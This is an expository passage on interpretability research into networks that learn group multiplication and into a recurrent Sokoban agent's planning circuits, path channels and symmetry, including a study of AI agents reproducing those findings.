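Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects, and came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a left coset if the element is on the left, and a right coset if it is on the right. In S5, the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object in place form a subgroup. Its left cosets sort all 120 rearrangements into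 five sets of 24, according to where the first object goes. Its right cosets sort them by which object ends up in first place.

For example, a neuron can use cosets to detect whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The rearrangement b acts first and moves that object to some place m. Then a moves the contents of some place n to place 5. The object therefore ends up in place 5 exactly when m = n. If the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can add the value of n and subtract the value of m, which gives zero exactly when m = n.

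A ReLU neuron fires only when this total is positive, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed fires when it is negative. If either fires, the product does not move the object from place 1 to place 5, and the output weights increase the scores of rearrangements that don't make that move. Together, the 25 pairs of starting and final places are enough to identify any rearrangement by elimination.

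Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For over 99% of the neurons, sorting the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's response, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Apart from the sign representation, whose matrices are just 1 and −1, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication.

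The coset account also explains why the network's scores had looked like characters. The score of c depends on how many cosets contain both ab and c. For the cosets above, this is the number of places whose contents ab and c send to the same destination, which is also the number of objects abc⁻¹ leaves in place. That number equals the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus one. The two algorithms therefore rank the answers identically, so data on the scores cannot distinguish them.

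Stander and colleagues tested the mechanism by making changes whose effects the coset account predicts. For instance, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should destroy the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0% when they did this. Reversing both signs should preserve the cancellation, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each neuron a complete on/off switch, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They still warned that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in a setting this simple.

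In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) repeated the interventions used to test the coset account on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using cosets. The results still went in the same direction as before. Passing all the interventions is therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing any one of them could have refuted it.

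### Twenty-five neurons that trade places

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space, and in that space there are five evenly spaced vectors that its matrices merely permute. They are the four-dimensional counterpart of the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, u for the first input and u′ for the second, and all the neurons share another vector v. The neuron's activation is

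max(0, u·R(a)v − v·R(b)u′)

and it changes the score of c by −u·R(c)u′ times that activation, up to a constant.

The first term, u·R(a)v, is a weighted sum of the entries of R(a), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also equals R(a)⁻¹u·v. Since R(a)⁻¹u is always one of the five vectors, the term can take only five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have this form. Both earlier teams were right about single neurons, but neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine.

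If we replace a with ga, the neuron for u and u′ takes on the activation that the neuron for R(g)⁻¹u and u′ had before. The neurons swap activations, as in the two-neuron tanh network that ignores the order of its inputs, and the scores are permuted correspondingly. The same happens when b changes, so the network has learned to be equivariant in each input separately. The 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors, form a single orbit, so one explanation covers all of them.

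This account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in the earlier work. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, and networks learned the standard one much more often than the other. The other needs a set of at least ten vectors, so a complete circuit for it takes 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

### Proofs as tests of an explanation

Interventions had not settled the matter, so Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network and takes less computation than trying every input. Here, a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes that minimum. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only weaken it.

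1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

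Symmetry reduces the computation needed for the second step. S5 has 14,400 pairs of inputs, but if the idealised network is equivariant in both inputs, its margin is the same for all of them, so checking one pair is enough. The third step also has a shortcut that avoids running the real network on every pair. For a group of size n, checking every pair takes time proportional to n³ for each neuron, while the compact proof takes time proportional to n². An explanation that misses some of the structure either leaves more cases to check or produces an idealised network too far from the real one to give a strong guarantee.

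Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Checking this took about 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input. Another 10 fitted the explanation but got weaker guarantees. The remaining 45 did not fit it, either because v varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing, and the program could not guarantee any accuracy for them. Nobody could fully explain how these networks still answered correctly.

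A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Although a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, failing to get one is only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic.

The third step, comparing the idealised network with the real one, is essential. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that failed at modular addition because many of their training answers were wrong. They scored 0.40%, but idealised networks built from the phases of their waves (the positions of the peaks) scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that the original networks already contained a rough form of the right algorithm. They may have, but the idealised networks also benefited from the researchers' knowledge of what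 clean waves should look like. The idealised networks' accuracy therefore cannot show how the original networks produced their answers, which were nearly all wrong.

### Does training have to find representations?

All these studies began with trained networks. As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, the fact that waves can represent modular addition does not mean that training must produce them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analysed how they arise during training in two-layer networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the theory to every finite group.

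They prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. Each neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output, and each set can be described by a matrix of coefficients for that representation. They also prove that each matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The output matrix is also proportional to the product of the two input matrices. In modular addition, this means the phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the input waves.

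The proof treats training as climbing a landscape whose height measures how well the three matrices agree. It shows that every resting point other than the ones described is either unstable or reachable only from a negligible set of starting weights. It relies on several assumptions:

- The network has two layers, and its neurons square their input instead of using ReLU.
- It trains on the complete multiplication table, so there are no unseen products to generalise to.
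- Each set of weights keeps a fixed length and changes continuously, without the discrete steps of ordinary training.
- The scores are small enough to replace the usual loss with a simpler approximation. The theorem describes where training on the approximation ends up, and He and colleagues prove only that the two stay close for a limited time.

These conditions exclude the networks in the dispute, which used ReLU and were trained on part of the table. But Wu and colleagues had found the same rank-one matrices and product rule in their ReLU networks, so the theorem's result probably holds beyond its assumptions.

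The theorem concerns single neurons. He and colleagues also proved that the whole network gets every answer right, but that proof covers only some groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, such as addition modulo an odd number. In that example, with infinitely many neurons, the network's scores amount to 2 points for a + b and 1 point each for a + a and b + b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets two points, while 6 and 5 get one each. For groups like S5, nobody has proved how the neurons' representations and directions are distributed. This leaves open how the neurons combine, which is what the dispute over matrices and cosets was about.

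### What the group left undecided

Researchers knew which building blocks to look for because they knew the group, and without that knowledge the multiplication network looked like noise. But the group did not determine which building blocks a network would use. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and a network can use any of these sets to add modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and data learned different representations, and different numbers of them, depending on the random seed.

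Even the general tendencies depend on the details of training. In 50 networks trained on S5, the one-dimensional sign representation and the four-dimensional standard one were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. In the very wide networks of He and colleagues, trained on rearrangements of four objects, neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which initially favor such representations. The first study counted networks and the second counted neurons, but either pattern would be hard to predict from the group alone.

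The symmetry group also did not determine how a network combines its inputs, which could be by the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or 25 neurons that trade places. Researchers had to work that out from the weights, and they disagreed about it for two years even though they agreed on the group, the architecture and most of the measurements.

Knowing the symmetry helps much less with a maze-solving agent than with a network that computes a multiplication table. The table's symmetries connect every input to every other, whereas D4 connects each maze to at most seven others and doesn't determine the route through any of them. Searching forward from the agent and searching backward from the exit are both equivariant under D4, so even a perfectly equivariant agent could be doing either.

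## How does the best-understood learned planner work?

The best-understood learned planner plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It searches for routes forward from the boxes and backward from the squares where the boxes have to go, extending both at the same time. Its designers gave it no planning procedure and no built-in symmetry under rotation or reflection, but researchers have traced much of its planning to particular channels and weights.

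### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The agent can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer squares are all wall. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

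The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study whether an agent can learn to plan without a model of its environment or a built-in search, both of which MuZero has. The paper argued that an agent can, based on the DRC's behaviour. The DRC needs relatively little training data, copes with layouts it has never seen, and solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. But good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so this evidence could not settle whether the DRC plans.

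The most studied version is DRC(3,3). An encoder with two convolutions turns a picture of the board into 32 channels. Three ConvLSTM layers then process the result in sequence. This stack runs three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, with one number per board square in each channel. The hidden state carries over between ticks and between moves. After the last tick, a small ordinary network reads the top layer's hidden state and chooses the move.

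Inside a ConvLSTM layer, four sets of numbers called gates control the update. Each gate adds up three convolutions and a constant:

A = W_e ∗ e + W₁ ∗ h_below + W₂ ∗ h_own + b

Here e is the encoded board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below, and h_own is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's state from the previous tick instead. Each gate has its own weights. Gates i and o apply tanh to A, so they can be negative, while gates j and f apply a sigmoid, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The layer then updates a memory c and computes its new hidden state h:

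c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Gate j controls how much new information enters the memory at each square, and almost none enters where j is close to 0. The filters W₁ and W₂ are 3 × 3, so each layer can move information only one square, except through a summary of the whole board that the network also passes along.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights. It learned by reinforcement learning alone, over 2 billion steps of play. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels it did not train on, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. If it has to stand still for six steps before its first move, it solves more of the medium levels (81.3%) and hard levels (49.7%).

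### The plan that probes found

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for two properties of each square: how the agent will next arrive there, and in which direction it will next push a box away from there. Either answer can be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations of one layer at that square. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

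Bush and colleagues read the probes at each tick and saw plans develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed boards with a short route and a long one. They made 25 boards for the agent's walk and 25 for pushing a box, and used each in all eight rotations and reflections. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the desired first move at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, and pushed the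 box the long way in 56% to 81%. Adding random directions of similar size made the agent walk the long way in about 30% of cases and push the box the long way in 4% to 32%.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using difficult benchmark levels instead of handmade ones. Their box probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction for a box, the agent pushed the box in that direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures seemed to be cases where the new push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. For the agent's own moves, the corresponding rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, so the network's plan seems to consist mainly of box moves.

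They also explained why extra time helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. During these circles, the plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other episodes. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Circling therefore seems to give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

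The hidden state carries over between moves, so a network with fewer layers can build its plan over more moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied probes like those of Bush and colleagues to related Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per move. A four-layer agent started with a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, which caught up within a few moves and performed almost as well.

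### Reading the plan without probes

Probes reveal what the plan is, but not how the weights produce it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspects all 96 hidden-state channels of the released network. It finds that many individual channels hold part of the plan, and calls these path channels. In a box-right channel, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a box-down channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a box-right channel on the next two.

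| Channels | What they mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, across the whole board | 4 |
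| Entity | Targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. They are hard to spot because some mark a planned move with a large negative number, and most of the network's channels are shifted by a square relative to the board. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the moves that the agent and boxes later made. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations. Without the future moves, the correlation was 0.21, so these channels contain much more than a copy of the board.

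Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another down from the same square. The short-term right channel stores the first push, and the long-term down channel stores the second. While the first push is pending, the short-term right channel keeps gate j of the short-term down channel nearly closed. Once the agent has made that push, the gate opens and the second push moves from the long-term down channel to the short-term one.

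### How a route grows

The encoder starts each route at both ends, the box and the target. It contains no nonlinear step, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its two convolutions with the one that feeds a gate into a single 9 × 9 filter from the picture of the board to that gate. For the box-movement channels, these filters generally activate a few squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction, and a few squares before a target where a push in that direction would bring a box closer to it.

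Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. These 3 × 3 filters connect path channels to one another and work in both directions. The examples below are for a box moving right, possibly with a turn downwards. Other directions have their own kernels.

| Kernel | Push already in the plan | Push that the kernel adds |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, straight | Right from a square | Right from the next square to the right |
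| Forward, turning | Right from a square | Down from the next square to the right |
| Backward, straight | Right from a square | Right from the next square to the left |
| Backward, turning | Down from a square | Right from the next square to the left |

The last row works because a box that moves down out of a square may have entered it from the left. Straight kernels have larger weights than turning kernels, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

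These kernels encode the fact that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. In an MDP, this fact is part of the transition function T(s′ | s, a). The DRC has learned part of this function, although it never receives the function and isn't trained to predict the next board.

On their own, the kernels would extend routes past the target and into walls. Other weights prevent this by adding negative values at the squares where a route should stop. Some of these values come directly from the encoder and others from the channels that mark targets. Taufeeque and colleagues show this for a finished box-right route, where the extension kernels add positive values at the box and the target, and the negative values cancel them.

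### How a route disappears

The same kernels can also remove a route, because they carry negative as well as positive values. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20 × 20 board with a dead end. The search backward from the target comes to a junction, which the box could have reached from above or from the left. Since straight kernels are stronger, the search continues upward. It turns at one wall and then runs into another.

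The network backtracks from the dead end without a separate mechanism for doing so. Gate o is strongly negative at wall squares, so a negative value appears at the dead end. The search has been growing opposite to the direction the box would move, so the forward kernels carry this value back to the junction. There it weakens the route from above until the route from the left takes over and connects with the route growing from the box.

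To test this, the experimenters flipped the sign of the negative activations around the dead end. The network then failed to backtrack and planned a route through the wall. They also ran the test on transitions from 512 levels, picking cases where a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels (± 5.0 points) and in 48.9% for short-term channels (± 3.3).

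The lower figure is unsurprising because negative values in short-term channels also have other causes, such as competition between directions. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not filter out those cases, so the evidence for backtracking is weaker in the short-term channels.

### How the network chooses a direction

The network may plan two directions for a square, but a box can leave it in only one. A winner-takes-all circuit in the short-term box-movement channels selects the direction. Each channel strengthens itself and suppresses the channels for other directions at the same square, so a small lead quickly grows. Long-term channels are not part of this circuit, so the network can keep a later push in the plan.

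Taufeeque and colleagues tested the circuit on a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right, the other right then down. Both routes began with similar activations, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This circuit formed early in training. For the first 10 million steps, the weights between the relevant channels were close to zero and showed, if anything, the opposite pattern. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction strengthened itself and suppressed the others. The weights kept growing afterwards, but the pattern stayed the same.

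### From a plan to a move

The network still has to turn a plan for boxes into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand directly above it, so one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel, shifted one square up. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find the agent a path to the box.

The grid-next-action channels extract the agent's next move from this plan. They combine the agent-movement and box-movement channels with a signal marking the agent's position, leaving only the move from its current square. The pooled-next-action channels spread this move across the whole board, and the final network uses them to select the action.

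After the agent moves, the encoder uses the new image of the board to remove that move from the plan. Its filters respond to the new position of the agent or box with the opposite sign to the plan's representation of the move, which cancels the part of the route just completed.

### One box, from start to target

Suppose a box is in the top left corner of an open 3 × 3 area and its target is in the bottom right corner. The squares around the area are free, and the agent is two squares above the box. This is a simplified version of the level with two equal routes.

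1. The encoder marks pushes down and right from the box's square. It also marks a push right from the square to the left of the target and a push down from the square above it.
2. The extension kernels fill in the rest, working from both ends. The plan now contains both routes:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Box: down or right | Right | Down |
| Middle row | Down | | Down |
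| Bottom row | Right | Right | Target |

3. At the box's square, "down" and "right" compete. In the experiment, "down" won. The route through the top right corner fades, leaving two pushes down followed by two pushes right.
4. The agent-movement channels turn this into a walk. The agent steps down once, which puts it directly above the box, and then pushes the box down twice. Each push disappears from the plan once the agent has made it.
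5. The box is now in the bottom left corner with the agent above it, but a push to the right has to come from the left. The agent-movement channels add a detour of one step left and one step down.
6. The agent pushes the box right twice. The stopping signals at the target have kept the plan from continuing any further.

The network starts moving before it finishes planning. In the experiment, both routes were visible during the first step, and the network had settled the choice at the box's square by the end of the second. An agent that starts right next to a box may therefore have to push it before the plan is complete, which fits the finding that pacing and extra thinking time help.

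### How strong is the evidence?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels store the plan by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the latest observation and the other channels, so the test mainly removes long-term information. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter far more than the others, though the others have some effect.

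In another experiment, the researchers tested the labels by changing activations on 10,000 moves from ordinary levels in a way that should make the agent choose a different action, and counted how often this worked.

| Activations changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
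| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two scores near 100% are weak evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the final choice of move. The scores for the movement channels are more informative, but the test is lenient, since an attempt counts as a success if any alternative action works. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also detect channels that merely correlate with the plan. That would explain the large gap for agent moves, but for box moves the channels score less than four points higher than the probe, and each score has a margin of error of more than two points. The main advantage of path channels over probes is that a researcher can follow the weights from one channel to the next.

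Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not limited to one training run. The mechanism also suggested that strengthening the weights that extend and maintain the original network's plans could help it on boards much larger than those it trained on.

### Does it search, and what does it value?

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they could not find a representation of how good each plan was. The later work found competing routes and a circuit that chooses between them, so the network meets part of this definition. But the circuit compares the strength of activations, which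 isn't quite the same as the value of the plans.

In one test, experimenters started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already in its hidden state, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, even though every extra step costs points. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. So the network seems to choose whichever route is closest to completion. This usually favours short routes, because they have fewer squares to fill and each convolution extends a route by one square.

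Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels still resemble a value function, since targets send out positive activation, obstacles send out negative activation, and the network selects the strongest route. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the network's release, used the same term but warned that the network may not behave like a utility maximiser. This warning seems justified because the network's choice between the two unfinished routes did not follow the rewards it was trained on.

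Whatever the answer to this question, the network meets the definition of having a planning circuit, because its path channels represent future moves and changing them changes what the agent does. It also meets much of the stricter definition that Bush and colleagues use, because the negative values at obstacles rule out routes that would not work.

### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, and they were among the 37 channels whose erasure reduced the solve rate by only 10.5%. However, that test left computation within a single step largely intact, so the unlabelled channels could still be important within a step. The 29 combined-path channels are labelled only loosely, and the detailed notes for some of them are little more than guesses.

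The clear straight and turning patterns in the kernels are averages over many filters. Among the individual filters from one box-down channel to another, many match the ideal pattern but most do not, often only because the pattern is shifted or includes an extra square or two. The averages explain what these filters do together, but not why each one has its particular weights.

Two behaviours are also unexplained. The agent sometimes saves walking by carrying out part of its plan for one box, working on another, and then returning to the first. Nobody knows how the network decides when to switch. Sometimes a seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle, also makes the network choose a different plan that is no better.

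Taufeeque and colleagues do not report replacing the circuit with one built by hand from their explanation. Without an account of how the network switches between boxes, such a replacement would probably fail on levels where the order of pushes matters.

### Can AI agents find the plan by themselves?

Human researchers took several years to find this mechanism. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested how much of the earlier work AI agents could reproduce. Chung also co-wrote the study by Bush and colleagues. Six agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in a shared research environment called Station. They received the trained Sokoban network, the game and the question of whether the network forms internal plans. They had no web access or human help during the runs.

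Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the main results of the human study into 11 findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. An AI model graded the results, and its judgments matched those of one of the human study's authors in 64 of 66 sampled cases. Two other research systems with the same amount of experiment time recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings.

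The agents did best at finding the plan with probes. They were weaker at describing how it develops and at changing it, and they failed to discover that the network plans forward from boxes and backward from targets. That discovery requires using a working probe to watch the plan grow, and the agents often struggled to build on their earlier results. Station encourages persistence through a supervising agent, which discourages the others from changing direction too early, and through regular reviews of each agent's own work. Without these two features, the agents recovered only 57.9% of the findings, and the results on changing the plan worsened most.

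The human study was public before some of these models came out, so they may have seen it in training. That probably explains little of the result, because the competing systems used some or all of the same models and recovered far less. The 11 findings all concern what probes can show, and none is about individual channels or kernels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents could have worked out how the weights produce the plan.

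## How symmetric is that planner, and why is it not fully symmetric?

Sokoban's rules have the full symmetry of the square. If we rotate or mirror a level and change the moves to match, every push, penalty and reward stays the same. The DRC architecture has none of this symmetry built in, though its convolutions give it approximate translation symmetry.

Translation symmetry fails at the edges of the board, where the convolutions extend past the last square and an extra input channel marks the border. It fails completely in the network that reads the top layer and chooses the move, because that network has a separate weight for every channel at every square. It holds about 0.8 million of the DRC's 1.29 million weights. The DRC may exploit this asymmetry. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that one channel tracks the elapsed time or the expected score on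 a single border square, which is free for this use because border squares are always wall and plans never involve them.

### One mechanism in four directions

Taufeeque and colleagues collected their data to explain how the network plans, not to test its symmetry, so their results allow only an indirect check. A direct check would be to run the network on rotated levels and compare the action probabilities.

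Several results suggest approximate rotation symmetry. The network has box-movement and agent-movement channels for all four directions, and exactly one grid-next-action channel and one pooled-next-action channel for each direction. The averaged kernels that extend a route look alike in all four directions, in this network and in the four others that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random seeds. The channel labels also fit about equally well across directions. Predictions of the box-movement channels from objects and future moves had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.72 for up, 0.63 for down, 0.68 for left and 0.66 for right. For the agent-movement channels, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.53.

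### Where the copies fail

If every layer were exactly equivariant under rotation, each box-right channel would have a box-up, a box-left and a box-down counterpart in the same layer. All four would look the same number of steps ahead, and the number of channels would be the same for every direction. The published labels give these numbers:

| Channels | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
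| Box movement, short-term | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Box movement, long-term | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent movement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Grid next action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled next action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The imbalance is greater within single layers. The middle layer has no box-up channel, and the top layer has no box-down channel. Only the bottom layer has short-term box channels for all four directions, and no layer has a full set of long-term box channels or agent-movement channels. At most 12 of the table's 38 channels can therefore belong to full sets of four, and eight of those 12 are next-action channels.

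These counts depend on hand-assigned labels. An automatic method found 31 box channels in the same network, while hand labeling found 20, and some of the missing counterparts may be among the 29 combined-path channels. But exact copies would be equally easy to label, so this uncertainty should not produce unequal counts in an exactly symmetric network.

The automatic counts for the other networks also suggest that the symmetry is only approximate. Exact rotation symmetry would make every total divisible by four. In one of the five networks, this holds for the box channels (28), the agent channels (8) and each next-action type (4), but not for the long-term channels (5) or the short-term channels (31). Taufeeque and colleagues did not publish counts by direction for the other networks. Those counts would show whether "up" always has the fewest box channels, which would suggest a cause in the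 architecture or the levels, or whether the direction with the fewest varies by chance.

The channels' positions only partly fit the symmetry. According to offsets computed by Taufeeque and colleagues, 71 of the 96 channels store information about a square one or two squares away from it. Seventy of these shifts go up, left or both, one goes down, and none goes right. The encoder's 4 × 4 filters may cause this, because a filter of even width has no middle square and must sit off-centre. Shifts like these can still form an exact orbit, and in one family they do. In the bottom layer, the short-term box channels for right, up, left and down (counting one of the two right channels) store a square's information in the four squares of a 2 × 2 block, and each quarter turn of the direction moves the storage square one step around the block. The grid-next-action channels don't form an exact orbit,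 which would require their four shifts to be either all the same or all different. Their up, down and right channels have the same shifts as in the box family, but the left channel has the same shift as the down channel.

A researcher can undo the shifts before comparing channels, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, but the shifts still affect what the weights can do. A 3 × 3 filter between two unshifted channels can extend a route by one square in any direction. If the receiving channel stores its information one square to the left, the same filter can extend a route up to two squares to the right but cannot extend it to the left.

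The winner-takes-all weights are also uneven. If they were symmetric under D4, they would have only three values: one for a direction's effect on itself, one for its effect on the opposite direction, and one for its effect on the perpendicular directions. But in the DRC, "down" strengthens itself more than "right" does, a bias that Taufeeque and colleagues point out.

Direction also matters when the plan contains two pushes from the same square. After the first push, the activation of the later push's long-term channel falls if the later push goes down, left or right, but not if it goes up.

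The similar-looking kernels are weaker evidence of symmetry than they seem, because averages can hide differences between filters. For example, two box-right filters with strengths 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two box-up filters with strengths of 0.5 each, but deleting the strongest filter would nearly disable the first pair and only halve the second. Most individual box-down filters also do not match the ideal pattern. The DRC is best described as having learned one method of planning and implemented it once for each of the four directions, using different parts each time.

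### What did symmetry save the researchers?

Translation symmetry saved by far the most work. On a 10 × 10 board, the hidden state has 9,600 numbers, but because the network is convolutional, a researcher can describe them as 96 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand, so rotation symmetry saved them almost no labelling work. If they had labelled one member of each complete family and assumed the rest were copies, they would have skipped at most nine channels.

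Symmetry helped more with the explanation. A route can grow forward or backward, and each way it can continue straight in four ways or turn in eight, which makes 24 kinds of extension. D4 reduces them to four. Taufeeque and colleagues also presented several case studies in only one or two directions. They showed how a route stops at a target for a box moving right, and how down competes with right. Repeating each case study in every orientation would have taken four to eight times as many experiments. Since the kernels are so similar, we can reasonably assume that these mechanisms carry over to the other directions, but the long-term "up" channel suggests that some details will not.

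### Larger boards as a test of translation

If the DRC plans in the same way at every square, it should be able to plan on boards larger than those it trained on. The part that chooses the move accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move at each square, and combined the probes' outputs across the board. This replacement has only 135 parameters and chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

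With the replacement, the network solved 221 of 486 levels of the original size (45%), 38 of 203 levels with one side longer than ten squares (19%), and 64 of 484 with both sides longer (13%). The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes it had seen in training. Planning evidently doesn't depend on fixed positions. The drop in success rate is weaker evidence about translation symmetry, because large levels are harder in other ways and the replacement also makes mistakes.

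A cleaner test used levels made up of one long zig-zag corridor. The network solved them up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however much thinking time it had. Translation symmetry guarantees that every square follows the same rule, but the rule may still break down after many repetitions. In the DRC, the activation fades as a route gets longer. If each extension passed on 90% of the activation, for example, 35% would be left after 10 squares and only 4% after 30.

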